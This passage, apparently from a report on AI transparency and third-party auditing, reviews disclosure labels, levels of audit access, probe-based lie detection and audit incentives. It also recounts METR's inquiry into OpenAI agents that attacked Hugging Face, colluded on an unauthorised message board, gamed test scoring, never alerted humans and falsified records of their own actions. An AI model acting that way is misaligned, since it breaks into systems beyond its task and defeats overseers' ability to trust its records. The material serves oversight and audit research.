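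The letter also cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI in which about 90 percent of more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important. The respondents were members of the coalition, which promotes model cards, and they may value transparency without reading the cards. The coalition had also introduced its own cards in 36 health systems, which is more telling. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, part of a guide to clinical AI, also credits the rule with leading several academic medical centres to adopt model cards for tools they had built.

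ONC finalised its decision on October 26, 2026, and the labels will stop being compulsory on December 28. The agency had proposed to cut 34 of the programme's 60 requirements but cut only 14, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026). It still dropped the label requirement, although a large majority of commenters opposed this, according to Nonalgorithmic. Some pointed out that the labels' real readers were hospitals' purchasing, governance and safety staff, not clinicians in the middle of a shift.

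Hospitals can still demand the 31 attributes in their contracts. A large hospital group probably has the bargaining power to get them, but a small hospital may not. Each hospital will also have to negotiate for information that the seller previously had to disclose once to everyone.

### How many buyers need to read a label

Supporters of disclosure rarely expect every customer to read it, but they hope a few careful buyers will discipline sellers for everyone else. In the earlier example of medication assistants, a seller who charged $10 earned $3 on a good one and $9 on a bad one. Suppose an honest label reveals which is which, and a share r of buyers read it and refuse the bad one. The seller of a bad assistant then earns 9 × (1 − r) dollars per potential customer, which is less than the $3 from a good one only if more than two-thirds of buyers read the label.

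Fewer buyers need to read the label when cutting quality saves less money. If a worse assistant cost only ten cents less to make, about 3 percent would have to read it. Even that may be too many to expect. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked visits to the websites of 90 software companies and reported in 2014 that only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement.

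A disclosure with few readers can still matter if those readers choose for other people or warn them. One purchasing committee decides for every customer of a pharmacy chain. Researchers, journalists and rivals can also use a disclosure that the public ignores. Most people never saw Meta's note that its Chatbot Arena entry was experimental, but those who did could tell everyone else. The Michigan researchers could compare their own accuracy figure for Epic's sepsis model with a published one.

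A restaurant hygiene grade is much easier to read than a model card. Los Angeles County introduced letter grades displayed in restaurant windows in 1998. In 2003 Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that inspection scores had risen, customers had become more sensitive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness had fallen by about 20 percent. Their study became a standard argument for disclosure.

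In 2019 Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined the hospital figures with better data. They found the same fall in Southern California counties that had not changed their grading. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck the region before Los Angeles introduced its grades, so illness would probably have fallen anyway. Restaurants may have become cleaner, but the best-known evidence that the grades kept people out of hospital no longer holds.

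### When sellers write the label

AI companies write most of their own disclosures, whereas hygiene grades come from public inspectors. Such disclosures can be inaccurate, as some have been in Apple's App Store. Since December 2020 Apple has required app makers to fill in a privacy label listing the data they collect, which it displays with a warning that it has not verified the information. In January 2021 Geoffrey Fowler of the *Washington Post* checked about two dozen apps and found false or misleading labels on more than a dozen. One game had the best possible label but sent Facebook and Google information that could identify the phone.

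Fowler could catch the game because anyone with the right software can see what data a phone sends. An outsider can't check a statement about training data in the same way. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer, but someone has to discover a false statement before the law can punish it.

A label can also become less useful even if everything on it stays true. *Beyond Algorithmic Disclosure for AI* (Yoo, 2024) points out that website owners who know how a search engine ranks pages can move theirs up without improving them. If a label for the invented assistant gave the share of questions the assistant refers to a pharmacist, the provider could make that figure look better by having it refer easy questions too. Customers would wait longer for answers, and those with hard questions would be no safer.

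### Why data and test results matter more than code

Some transparency proposals would have companies publish their code, or the factors a system considers and the weight it gives to each. Yoo, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that this reveals too little. A program may be too complex to understand. It may leave out race but use other facts that closely track it, or include race to correct for bias in the training data. Someone who read only the code could therefore approve a discriminatory system and reject one whose makers had corrected for bias.

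Training data can show where a system is likely to fail. Yoo's example is AI weather forecasting, which is fast and often very accurate but may struggle with rare extreme events because the records contain so few of them. Idaho's Medicaid formula gives another reason to look at the data, because the formula alone would not have shown how many records its makers had discarded.

Yoo also wants companies to disclose how they test their systems, because a pass means little without the test conditions. Some car seatbelts that had passed a crash test later failed when testers moved the weight, which changed the angle of the strain on the anchors. The pharmacy chain would want to know who wrote the test questions for the invented assistant, how many left out an important illness, who graded the answers and which version of the model produced them. One page on these points would be more useful to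 the chain than access to the model's billions of parameters.

Some failures appear only after release, so Yoo argues that evaluation has to continue while systems are in use. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, trading programs reacted to one another and US share indices fell by 9 to 10 percent within minutes. Nobody could have predicted this by inspecting each program separately. A label that a company completes before launch would also miss such failures, and it becomes less reliable with every update.

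Companies also have legitimate reasons to keep some of this information private. Training data can contain personal details and copyrighted work, and published test questions may end up in the training data of later models. Yoo notes that the US government may have to compensate companies if it reveals trade secrets they have given it. SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets from their public documents if they describe what kind of information they removed and why. A company can show this material to an outside assessor in confidence, but buyers then have to trust the assessor's judgement.

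## What an outside assessor needs to see

How much an outside assessor needs to see depends on the question they are trying to answer. Someone assessing the invented medication assistant might only ask it about painkillers, or might also want the numbers inside the language model, the provider's complaint records and an interview with the engineer who wrote the filter. Each addition takes up the companies' time and exposes more of their secrets, so they have reason to resist.

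### Kinds of access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four main kinds of access.

| Access | What the assessor can see or do | What it could help show about the invented assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Ask questions and read the answers | How often it refers kidney questions to a pharmacist |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | Whether it came close to giving a different dose |
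| White-box | See all the model's parameters and activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer), and retrain it | Whether it registered that the customer has kidney disease |
| Outside-the-box | Examine training data, code, documents and the company's own test results | Whether the provider knew about a fault before launch |

Interviews with staff fit best in the last row, because they also concern how a company built and tested its system. An assessor can have either this kind of access or access to the inside of the model without having the other.

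No single company in the invented example can grant all four. The provider can give an assessor access to its filter, records and staff, but it only rents the model, so the model developer would have to agree before anyone could look inside it. An assessor hired by the pharmacy chain might see only the answers unless the chain's contract with the provider allows more.

### The case against relying on answers

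Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit needs more than a model's answers. An assessor can try only a tiny share of the possible questions and has to guess which ones matter. With white-box access, the assessor can calculate how small changes to an input would move the model towards a failure, and follow the most promising ones. This search can find failures triggered by apparent gibberish that no human tester would think to type.

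An assessor also can't tell from an answer alone which part of a system produced it. Suppose the invented assistant declines to recommend a painkiller to a customer on blood thinners. The language model may have taken the blood thinners into account, or it may have recommended the painkiller and the provider's filter may have blocked the answer because the drug's name was on a list. If the filter blocked it, a later dangerous answer could get through by using a brand name missing from the list. An assessor who can switch the filter off can check whether the model still declines. Asking the assistant why it declined would not be enough, since language models' explanations often do not match how they reached their answers.

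Looking inside a model can sometimes provide evidence that a failure is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. If nobody can tell from the model's activations whether a user is conservative or liberal, the model probably isn't tailoring its answers to the user's politics. This would be stronger evidence than even-handed answers, though the methods for reading activations may miss information that is there.

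Retraining can reveal abilities that a developer has suppressed but not removed. Researchers have almost entirely undone the safety training of some models by retraining them on a small number of harmful examples. This matters most when customers can retrain a model or when someone might steal its parameters.

Some faults, such as the discarded records behind Idaho's Medicaid formula, are easier to find in a company's files than in its model. An assessor can use the company's own test results to decide where to look, and its records to learn what the company did about the problems it found.

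Companies worry that assessors will leak their secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest letting assessors run their analyses on the developer's computers without being able to copy the model's parameters, or work at the developer's offices. Other industries already accept similar arrangements. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors into nuclear facilities, and financial auditors see confidential accounts under contracts with penalties for disclosure.

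In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) make a good case that black-box access, where the assessor sees only the system's answers, should be the minimum for any audit. It provides direct evidence of how the system behaves, works for any type of model and carries less risk than deeper access. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' position, because a minimum can still be insufficient, but it leaves open which questions require deeper access.

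### Trading access for questions and computing power

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) later tested this in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They simulated assessors with different amounts of three resources: access to a model's internals, data from querying it and computing power. Each simulated assessor was a probe, a small neural network trained to carry out one audit task. They measured computing power by the number of parameters in the probe. If two combinations of resources produced equally good audits, an assessor could in principle substitute one for the other.

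The researchers first used probes to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. They trained 1,650 small classifiers, which sort cases into two classes, and gave the probes 4 to 100 queries to each. On a scale where the largest possible gap is 1, extra queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller probes. Using larger probes reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and access to the classifiers' internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

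This makes sense because a fairness gap is a difference in a system's outputs. An assessor who wanted to know whether the invented assistant refers customers who write in poor English to a pharmacist more often than it refers others would probably learn more by asking it several hundred more questions than by looking inside the model.

Internals mattered much more when the developer might be cheating. In the second task, a dishonest developer received one query but reported the model's response to another. The researchers chose the substitute query to reverse the model's prediction while leaving its confidence about the same. They measured how well a probe detected this with the AUC (AUROC in the paper), the same measure used for the sepsis model. Here, the AUC is the chance that the probe rates a random falsified response as more suspicious than a random honest one.

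Probes given only the prediction had an AUC of 0.50, the same as guessing, however many queries or parameters they had, because a bare "yes" or "no" doesn't show which input produced it. Adding the raw score behind the prediction raised the AUC by 0.08 on average, and adding the classifier's internal layers raised it by about 0.11 more. The layer nearest the input helped even when the probe already had the others, probably because it retained details of the substituted query that later layers had lost. The simulated developer did not try to forge the internal numbers as well, which would presumably make the falsification harder to catch.

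An assessor of the hypothetical assistant would face a similar problem if the provider sent audit questions to a better model than the one customers use. The assessor could guard against this by asking the questions through ordinary customer accounts, which would be easier than getting access to the model's internals, but this wouldn't work for a model that hasn't been released.

The third task used real language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. Some conversations included an instruction for the model to deceive the user about whether a statement was true. The probes received the user's question and the model's reply, but not the instruction, and had to classify the reply as a lie or not.

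| What the probe had | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no internal layers | 0.90 |
| 100 transcripts, one internal layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts, one internal layer | 0.98 |

A little access therefore made up for having much less data. The difference between 0.90 and 0.92 is too small to mean much by itself, but the probe with access needed only a thirtieth as many transcripts. Nearly all the benefit came from the layer closest to the output, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less on average. A developer might more readily share one layer than the whole model. The amount of access needed also varied between models. Probes that used only the text of replies scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral's model, so a rule based on tests of Gemma could give assessors of Mistral's model too little access.

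These lie detectors were much worse at recognising other kinds of lies. Goyal and colleagues tested them on models that pretended not to know something, deliberately changed their answers or misdescribed themselves. With full access and the most data, the average AUC fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind of lie to 0.67 on the new ones. For deliberately changed answers, it was 0.49 on Meta's Llama and 0.47 on Mistral's model, no better than guessing. More training data often made these results worse. The probes may have learned to detect the effects of an instruction to lie, which would be absent when a model lies for another reason.

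An assessor who reports that a detector found no lies should say which kinds of lie the detector was trained to recognise, because more access to the AI system cannot make up for a detector trained on the wrong kinds.

The study supports Casper and colleagues on falsified responses and, with reservations, on lies, but not on fairness gaps. However, the classifiers in the first two tasks were far simpler than current products. Each took five numbers as input and, judging by its layer sizes, had fewer than 1,000 parameters. Better probes might also achieve more with the same resources. The researchers did not test outside-the-box access, which covers training data, documents and staff, so the case for it needs other evidence. They cite one relevant experiment, in which a team with a model's parameters and training data uncovered its hidden objective, but a team that could only query the model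 did not.

### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit need to know how much access the assessor had, because "we found no problems" means little if the assessor lacked the access needed to find them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for audits of the companies that build the most advanced models.

| Level | Time and access | The kind of conclusion it supports | What it could still miss | Feasibility, as judged in January 2026 |
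|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; querying several versions of a system, limited company information | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new cyberattacks | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Achievable, with early pilots done |
| 2 | Months; some model internals, internal records, interviews across the company | The company's own test results hold up, and it followed its release rules for this product | Problems in areas the assessor did not sample; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
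| 3 | Years; full access to all models, authority to examine any decision | The company has carried out no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| 4 | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | The company has kept to agreed limits even if it tried hard to evade them | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

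Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 as a minimum for advanced AI in general and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a Level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a Level 2 audit $1 million or more. The higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. The small firm behind the invented assistant could hardly afford even a Level 1 audit, but it could benefit from an audit of the company whose model it rents.

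The levels also describe how much of a company the assessor has examined. An audit that is accurate about one part can still mislead about the whole, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. An assessor might examine a company's best-known product and miss a riskier one that only the company's staff use. Safe parts can also form an unsafe system. Suppose the invented assistant's language model reliably warns people with kidney disease about certain painkillers, but the provider tells it to keep every answer to two sentences. An audit of the model would correctly find that it gives the warning, but the assistant's customers might never see that warning.

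Even a thorough audit goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and to expire automatically when one of them changes. A certificate for the invented assistant could lapse whenever the provider changed the model, the instructions or the filter, and the assessor would then have to decide whether to do a new audit or only repeat a few tests. Certificates in information security and aviation already depend on continued compliance, but AI products change more often, and there is no agreement on how large a change must be to count.

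Different parts of an audit also need different schedules. A company's safety rules may need a review once or twice a year, while the behaviour of its public service needs continuous automatic checks. A major new release or a serious incident should prompt a separate review. A single annual certificate would therefore be too infrequent for the service.

### Asking how a company built its system

Most AI systems are not frontier models, and some fail because of decisions their makers made before writing any code. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, designed a process that covers a system's whole life, from the decision to build it to monitoring after launch. The assessor works out who was responsible for each stage, interviews those people, collects data and documents, and scores both how they worked and the results. A report then gives the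 system one of four overall grades.

The lowest grade is "inadequate access to perform the evaluation". This seems sensible, because a company that withholds its records then has that grade published instead of a favourable report based on whatever it chose to show. Brundage and colleagues similarly want auditors to draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors can.

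Kim and colleagues tried the process on two systems. The first was a tool for labeling business documents, which a large private firm had built and since abandoned. They learned from interviews with four employees that management had pushed for the project partly to show that the firm was doing something with AI, although there was little evidence that it would work. The second system was meant to help a public agency allocate housing assistance and was still being tested. One of its intended users wanted to know how it would affect people in need of housing but had no way to find out. The researchers could not have found these problems by querying the systems.

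The pilots show that interviews can uncover useful information, but they do not show that the full process works. The researchers collected no training data, performance records or documentation from either organisation, so they could not check what people told them against the results. Under their own scale, an assessor in that position might have to award the lowest grade. Staff turnover had also left gaps in what people knew, and three teams had worked on the housing system. Six outside experts were broadly positive about the process's design, although one could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to it.

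### METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI invited METR, an independent research organisation that evaluates advanced AI, to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail, so readers can judge what each kind of access contributed.

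| Term of the inquiry | What METR had |
|---|---|
| Investigators | Two METR staff and one researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation |
| Time at OpenAI's offices | Six days, over three visits |
| Scope | Seven agreed questions about events from June 26 to July 13 |
| Evidence | About 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, more than 70,000 of their messages and files, and conversations with nine researchers |
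| The main model involved | No ability to query it |
| Computing | About $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI |
| Publication | OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms |

METR still established that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated on a message board OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored rather than to steal its answers. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, which pushed them to look for ways to cheat. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical but continued. METR's search found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did so.

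These findings depended more on records than on access to the model. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the main model after the incident, and that even its own researchers could not use it. METR could use the agents' transcripts to reconstruct what they did, but it could not rerun the main model under changed conditions, the way the UK AI Security Institute did when it replayed Mythos 5. Whether OpenAI's agents would have done something worse in other circumstances was outside METR's scope.

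The inquiry also shows why an assessor should check what is missing from the evidence. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR took a random sample of messages from the board and tried to find the agents that had written them. Of 15 messages about the attack, it could trace only three. OpenAI traced six with a more detailed search. A larger check suggested that the transcripts covered only about 30 percent of the relevant activity.

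OpenAI then invited the investigators back and provided about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time METR identified a likely author for 99 of 100 sampled messages, a very large improvement. With one miss in 100, up to about 5 percent of all messages could still have come from agents outside the collection. The larger collection also changed the findings. METR learned only during the third visit that some agents had successfully falsified parts of the records of their own actions. It found clear evidence of this in about 7 percent of the transcripts, all in small tests.

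Three people could not read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. METR found that it made mistakes, including leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart, and was often biased in favor of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them but could not rule this out. Using another company's model for part of the analysis would have been a useful check, if OpenAI had been willing to share the transcripts with it.

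The agreed scope left out how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its planned fixes were adequate. OpenAI covered the wider incident in its own 37-page report, released on the same day as METR's 91-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI says it also engaged outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. METR neither saw that report before publication nor checked its claims, so readers should not treat METR's work as support for everything in it.

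OpenAI's right to remove information is less troubling because METR could say whether the removals mattered. The report opens with METR's statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers have to take METR's word for this. OpenAI also allowed only 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in METR's private report, and METR had to paraphrase some of the rest.

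METR called the exercise an excellent precedent and praised OpenAI's staff for their openness. A reader who commented on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong was much more critical of OpenAI's terms. The reader wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, and suggested that the law should require this after sufficiently serious incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had itself called for companies to log such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the companies' own investigations.

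OpenAI granted this access voluntarily, and California's SB 53 did not require it even to report the incident. OpenAI could have stopped sharing after the second visit, and METR would then have had to publish findings based on less than a third of the relevant activity, without knowing that agents had falsified some of their records.

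## Who pays outside assessors and who checks them

Many outside assessments of AI, like METR's inquiry at OpenAI, depend on the assessed company's cooperation, and the company usually pays for them too. A company that dislikes the result can hire a more lenient assessor the next year.

### What an honest report can cost

Suppose the provider of the invented medication assistant hires an assessor, which makes a profit of $10,000 a year from the contract and hopes to keep it for four more years. If the assessor reports that the assistant gives too much dangerous advice, the provider may hire a different one, and the assessor would lose $40,000 in future profit. The assessor can avoid that loss without lying outright, for instance by asking the assistant fewer questions about kidney disease or calling a serious fault minor.

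A regulator could repeat some assessments and ban assessors that misreport. Suppose it repeats one in five and always recognises a false report, and each client is worth $40,000 to the assessor. A false report then has an expected cost of $8,000 for each client the assessor has. An honest report could lose it one client, so the risk of a ban outweighs that loss only if the assessor has more than five clients. If the regulator also assigned the assessors, the provider could not drop one for an honest report. Even a small risk of a ban should then be enough to deter false reports, unless the provider offers a bribe.

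Some evidence from finance suggests that this pressure affects results. Companies that issue bonds often pay for their own credit ratings. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two rating agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business to lose.

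### The pollution audits in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996 Gujarat had required highly polluting factories to hire private auditors. The auditors visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and wastewater, and reported to the regulator.

The rules already required audit teams to renew their certification every two years, barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, and allowed the regulator to decertify auditors for inaccurate reports. But the regulator rarely checked their work. Factories outside the new system reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were presumably skipping some measurements.

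The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly placed 233 in a new system and left the other 240 in the old one. In the new system, they assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

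Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to factories in the old system. They found that 29 percent of the auditors' readings there falsely showed pollution within the legal limit. Many of the reported figures were just below the limit, where they looked plausible and were unlikely to attract attention. The new system reduced these false reports by 80 percent, or 23 percentage points.

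Some audit firms worked in both systems at once and reported more truthfully in the new one, which suggests that the incentives made the difference. About six months after the last audits, factories in the new system were emitting 28 percent less pollution, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by Duflo and colleagues' own research network. The dirtiest factories cut their emissions most, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

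The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor could take the higher fee and still skip the measurements if there were no back-checks, and a reputation for leniency would still attract clients if auditors were not assigned at random.

The new system made auditors more honest, but it did not help with factories that were never audited. In both groups, about three in ten factories filed no audit report in a given year, some because they disputed that the requirement applied to them.

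In 2015 Gujarat extended the reforms across the state. Software now assigns auditors at random and factories pay a fixed fee, so each factory funds its own audit without choosing the auditor or negotiating the price.

### What carries over to AI

AI assessors face similar incentives to Gujarat's auditors, but their work is harder to back-check. In Gujarat, auditors and colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places with the same methods. The nearest equivalent for the invented assistant would be a count of dangerous answers to a fixed type of question. If the true rate is 2 percent and two assessors each ask 1,000 questions, their results will usually differ by less than about 1.2 percentage points by chance. A larger gap would be a reason to investigate, though the provider might have updated the assistant between the two tests.

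Many conclusions in an AI audit depend on judgement, such as whether a company manages its risks adequately. Two honest experts could read the same files and disagree about that, so a regulator could hardly justify cutting one expert's pay for reaching a different conclusion.

Random assignment also works best when there are many assessors with similar skills. In the first year of the Gujarat trial, 42 audit firms worked in the two systems. Far fewer organisations can examine the inside of an advanced AI model, and a random draw might send a specialist in hiring software to assess a system that gives advice about medicines. A regulator could draw from a separate list for each speciality, but some lists would be very short. Companies would also want protection from an assessor that had recently worked for a competitor.

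Finally, factory owners had reason to fear an accurate report, because Gujarat's regulator could close their factories or have their water and electricity cut off. An accurate report on an AI product will have less effect if no regulator or customer acts on it. Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other industries or countries.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

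The main American test of compulsory AI audits so far is the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which the city began to enforce in July 2023. An employer may not use an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website and give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using the tool. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

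The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate to get an impact ratio. In the city's example, a tool selects 52.2 percent of white men and 41.2 percent of Native American women, which gives the women a ratio of 0.79. Under a rule of thumb that US regulators use, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of discrimination. But the group has only 17 women, so selecting one more would raise the ratio to 0.90. The rules let an auditor leave out a group this small, because it makes up less than 2 percent of the data.

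Employers published very few audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched 391 employers' websites as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports a search of more than a year that found 116 audits in 44 reports. These covered about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report found that more than 98 percent use software to manage applications, often with some automated screening.

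These figures don't show how many employers broke the law, because the law covers only some uses of these tools. Under the city's rules, an employer needs an audit if it relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the tool's score and an interview equal weight can therefore use the same software without an audit. Employers decide for themselves whether they are covered, and outsiders can't see how they make hiring decisions. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. *Null Compliance* is named for this situation, in which a missing audit doesn't show whether an employer has complied.

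Employers also have a reason to hide bad results. The law sets no minimum impact ratio, but a published ratio below 0.8 could help an applicant sue for discrimination. In interviews for a related study, auditors said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. They also said many hiring tools, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. Yet only nine of the 386 ratios that *Null Compliance* collected were below 0.8. This is consistent with employers publishing mainly favourable audits, but doesn't prove that they do.

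Even a published audit can miss bias. Gerchick and colleagues found that many tools' ratios might fall below 0.8 if the audits could count applicants whose race or sex was unknown. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so that the women's selection rate is 0.8 of the men's. If it also rejected 20 women who had left the question about sex blank, the true ratio would be 0.67. The law doesn't require auditors to look at age or disability, or to check whether the tool picks good workers.

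New York's definition of an independent auditor excludes anyone who helped to build, distribute or use the tool, and anyone who works for or has a financial stake in the employer or the tool's vendor. This rules out the most obvious conflicts, but an employer can still choose and pay its auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rules let the auditor decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An employer could therefore look for an auditor whose choices suit it.

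The city checked few of the results. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called the city's enforcement ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same group. The city relied on complaints to find violations, but 75 percent of the comptroller's test calls to its hotline never reached the right department. Applicants are also unlikely to complain if they don't know that a tool rejected them. The city has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. DLA Piper predicts stricter enforcement, but it is a law firm that advises employers on compliance and could gain business from that prediction.

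### The American schemes of 2026

In 2026 California, Illinois and the White House each adopted a plan for outside assessment of AI. Illinois went furthest in making it compulsory. From 2028, its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) will require annual independent audits of the largest developers of advanced models. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that California followed in September with two laws. SB 813 creates a system for approving assessors, and AB 1405 sets up a public register of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

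| Scheme | Is assessment compulsory? | Who chooses and pays the assessor? | Who can approve or remove the assessor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat since 2015 | Yes, for certain factories | Software chooses at random; the factory pays a fixed cost | The state pollution regulator |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Yes, for hiring tools within a narrow definition | The employer | No official approval needed |
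| California, SB 813 | No | The assessed company can do both; the fee cannot depend on the result | A state agency, under rules due by January 1, 2028 |
| White House accord | No; six companies volunteered | The company | No official approval needed |

Every American scheme in the table leaves the choice of assessor to the company. An audit requirement like Illinois's guarantees assessors some business, but developers could still favour lenient ones.

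SB 813 does the most to control who can be an assessor. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency will designate qualified auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs). It must consider their expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. It must also develop procedures for suspending or removing an IVO for reasons such as misstatements in an audit report or poor cybersecurity.

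An IVO may charge the assessed company a market rate but may not accept a fee that depends on the result. This prevents a company from paying extra for a good report, but the company can still choose another IVO next time, which is how the assessor in the earlier example lost $40,000. The law also doesn't require the agency to repeat any of an IVO's tests. Each IVO must report annually on its methods but need not publish what it found at each company. A pharmacy chain could therefore learn that its provider had hired a reputable assessor without learning how the assistant performed.

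In the White House accord at the end of September, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside assessors. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that in December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by the end of January. They also aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. These commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

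Desai points out in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the accord doesn't specify who is qualified to assess the companies, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could keep its promise by hiring either a demanding critic or a firm that helped design its safety controls. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments, so stricter qualifications would probably help it against some competitors, but the gap is still serious. There are only six signatories, so an assessor that earned equal revenue from each would lose a sixth of that revenue if one left.

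The invented provider is too small to be covered by the Illinois law and did not sign the accord. It could volunteer to be assessed by an IVO to reassure the pharmacy chain. The company whose model it rents might be covered by both schemes, but an audit of that company's safety controls could easily leave out advice about painkillers.

### Whether an audit protects a company in court

An early draft of SB 813 offered companies a much stronger reason to volunteer. It would have let private bodies certify AI models, according to the version history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care. To win, the injured person would have needed enough evidence to overcome that presumption.

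The final law contains no such presumption. It makes an audit to a recognised standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. A company can cite the audit in its defence, but the court can still find that the company was careless. Failing to meet a recognised standard does not by itself make a company liable.

This removes a serious danger. If a certificate protected a company from large claims, the company would have even more reason to seek a lenient assessor, and people harmed by the product would bear much of the cost. But companies also need a reason to volunteer for an audit, since it creates a written record of faults that an injured customer's lawyer may later try to use. New York's employers seem to have responded to a similar risk by keeping bad results private. If California offers little legal protection, IVOs may depend on customers such as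 hospitals and pharmacy chains refusing to buy unassessed products.

### The arguments over private assessors

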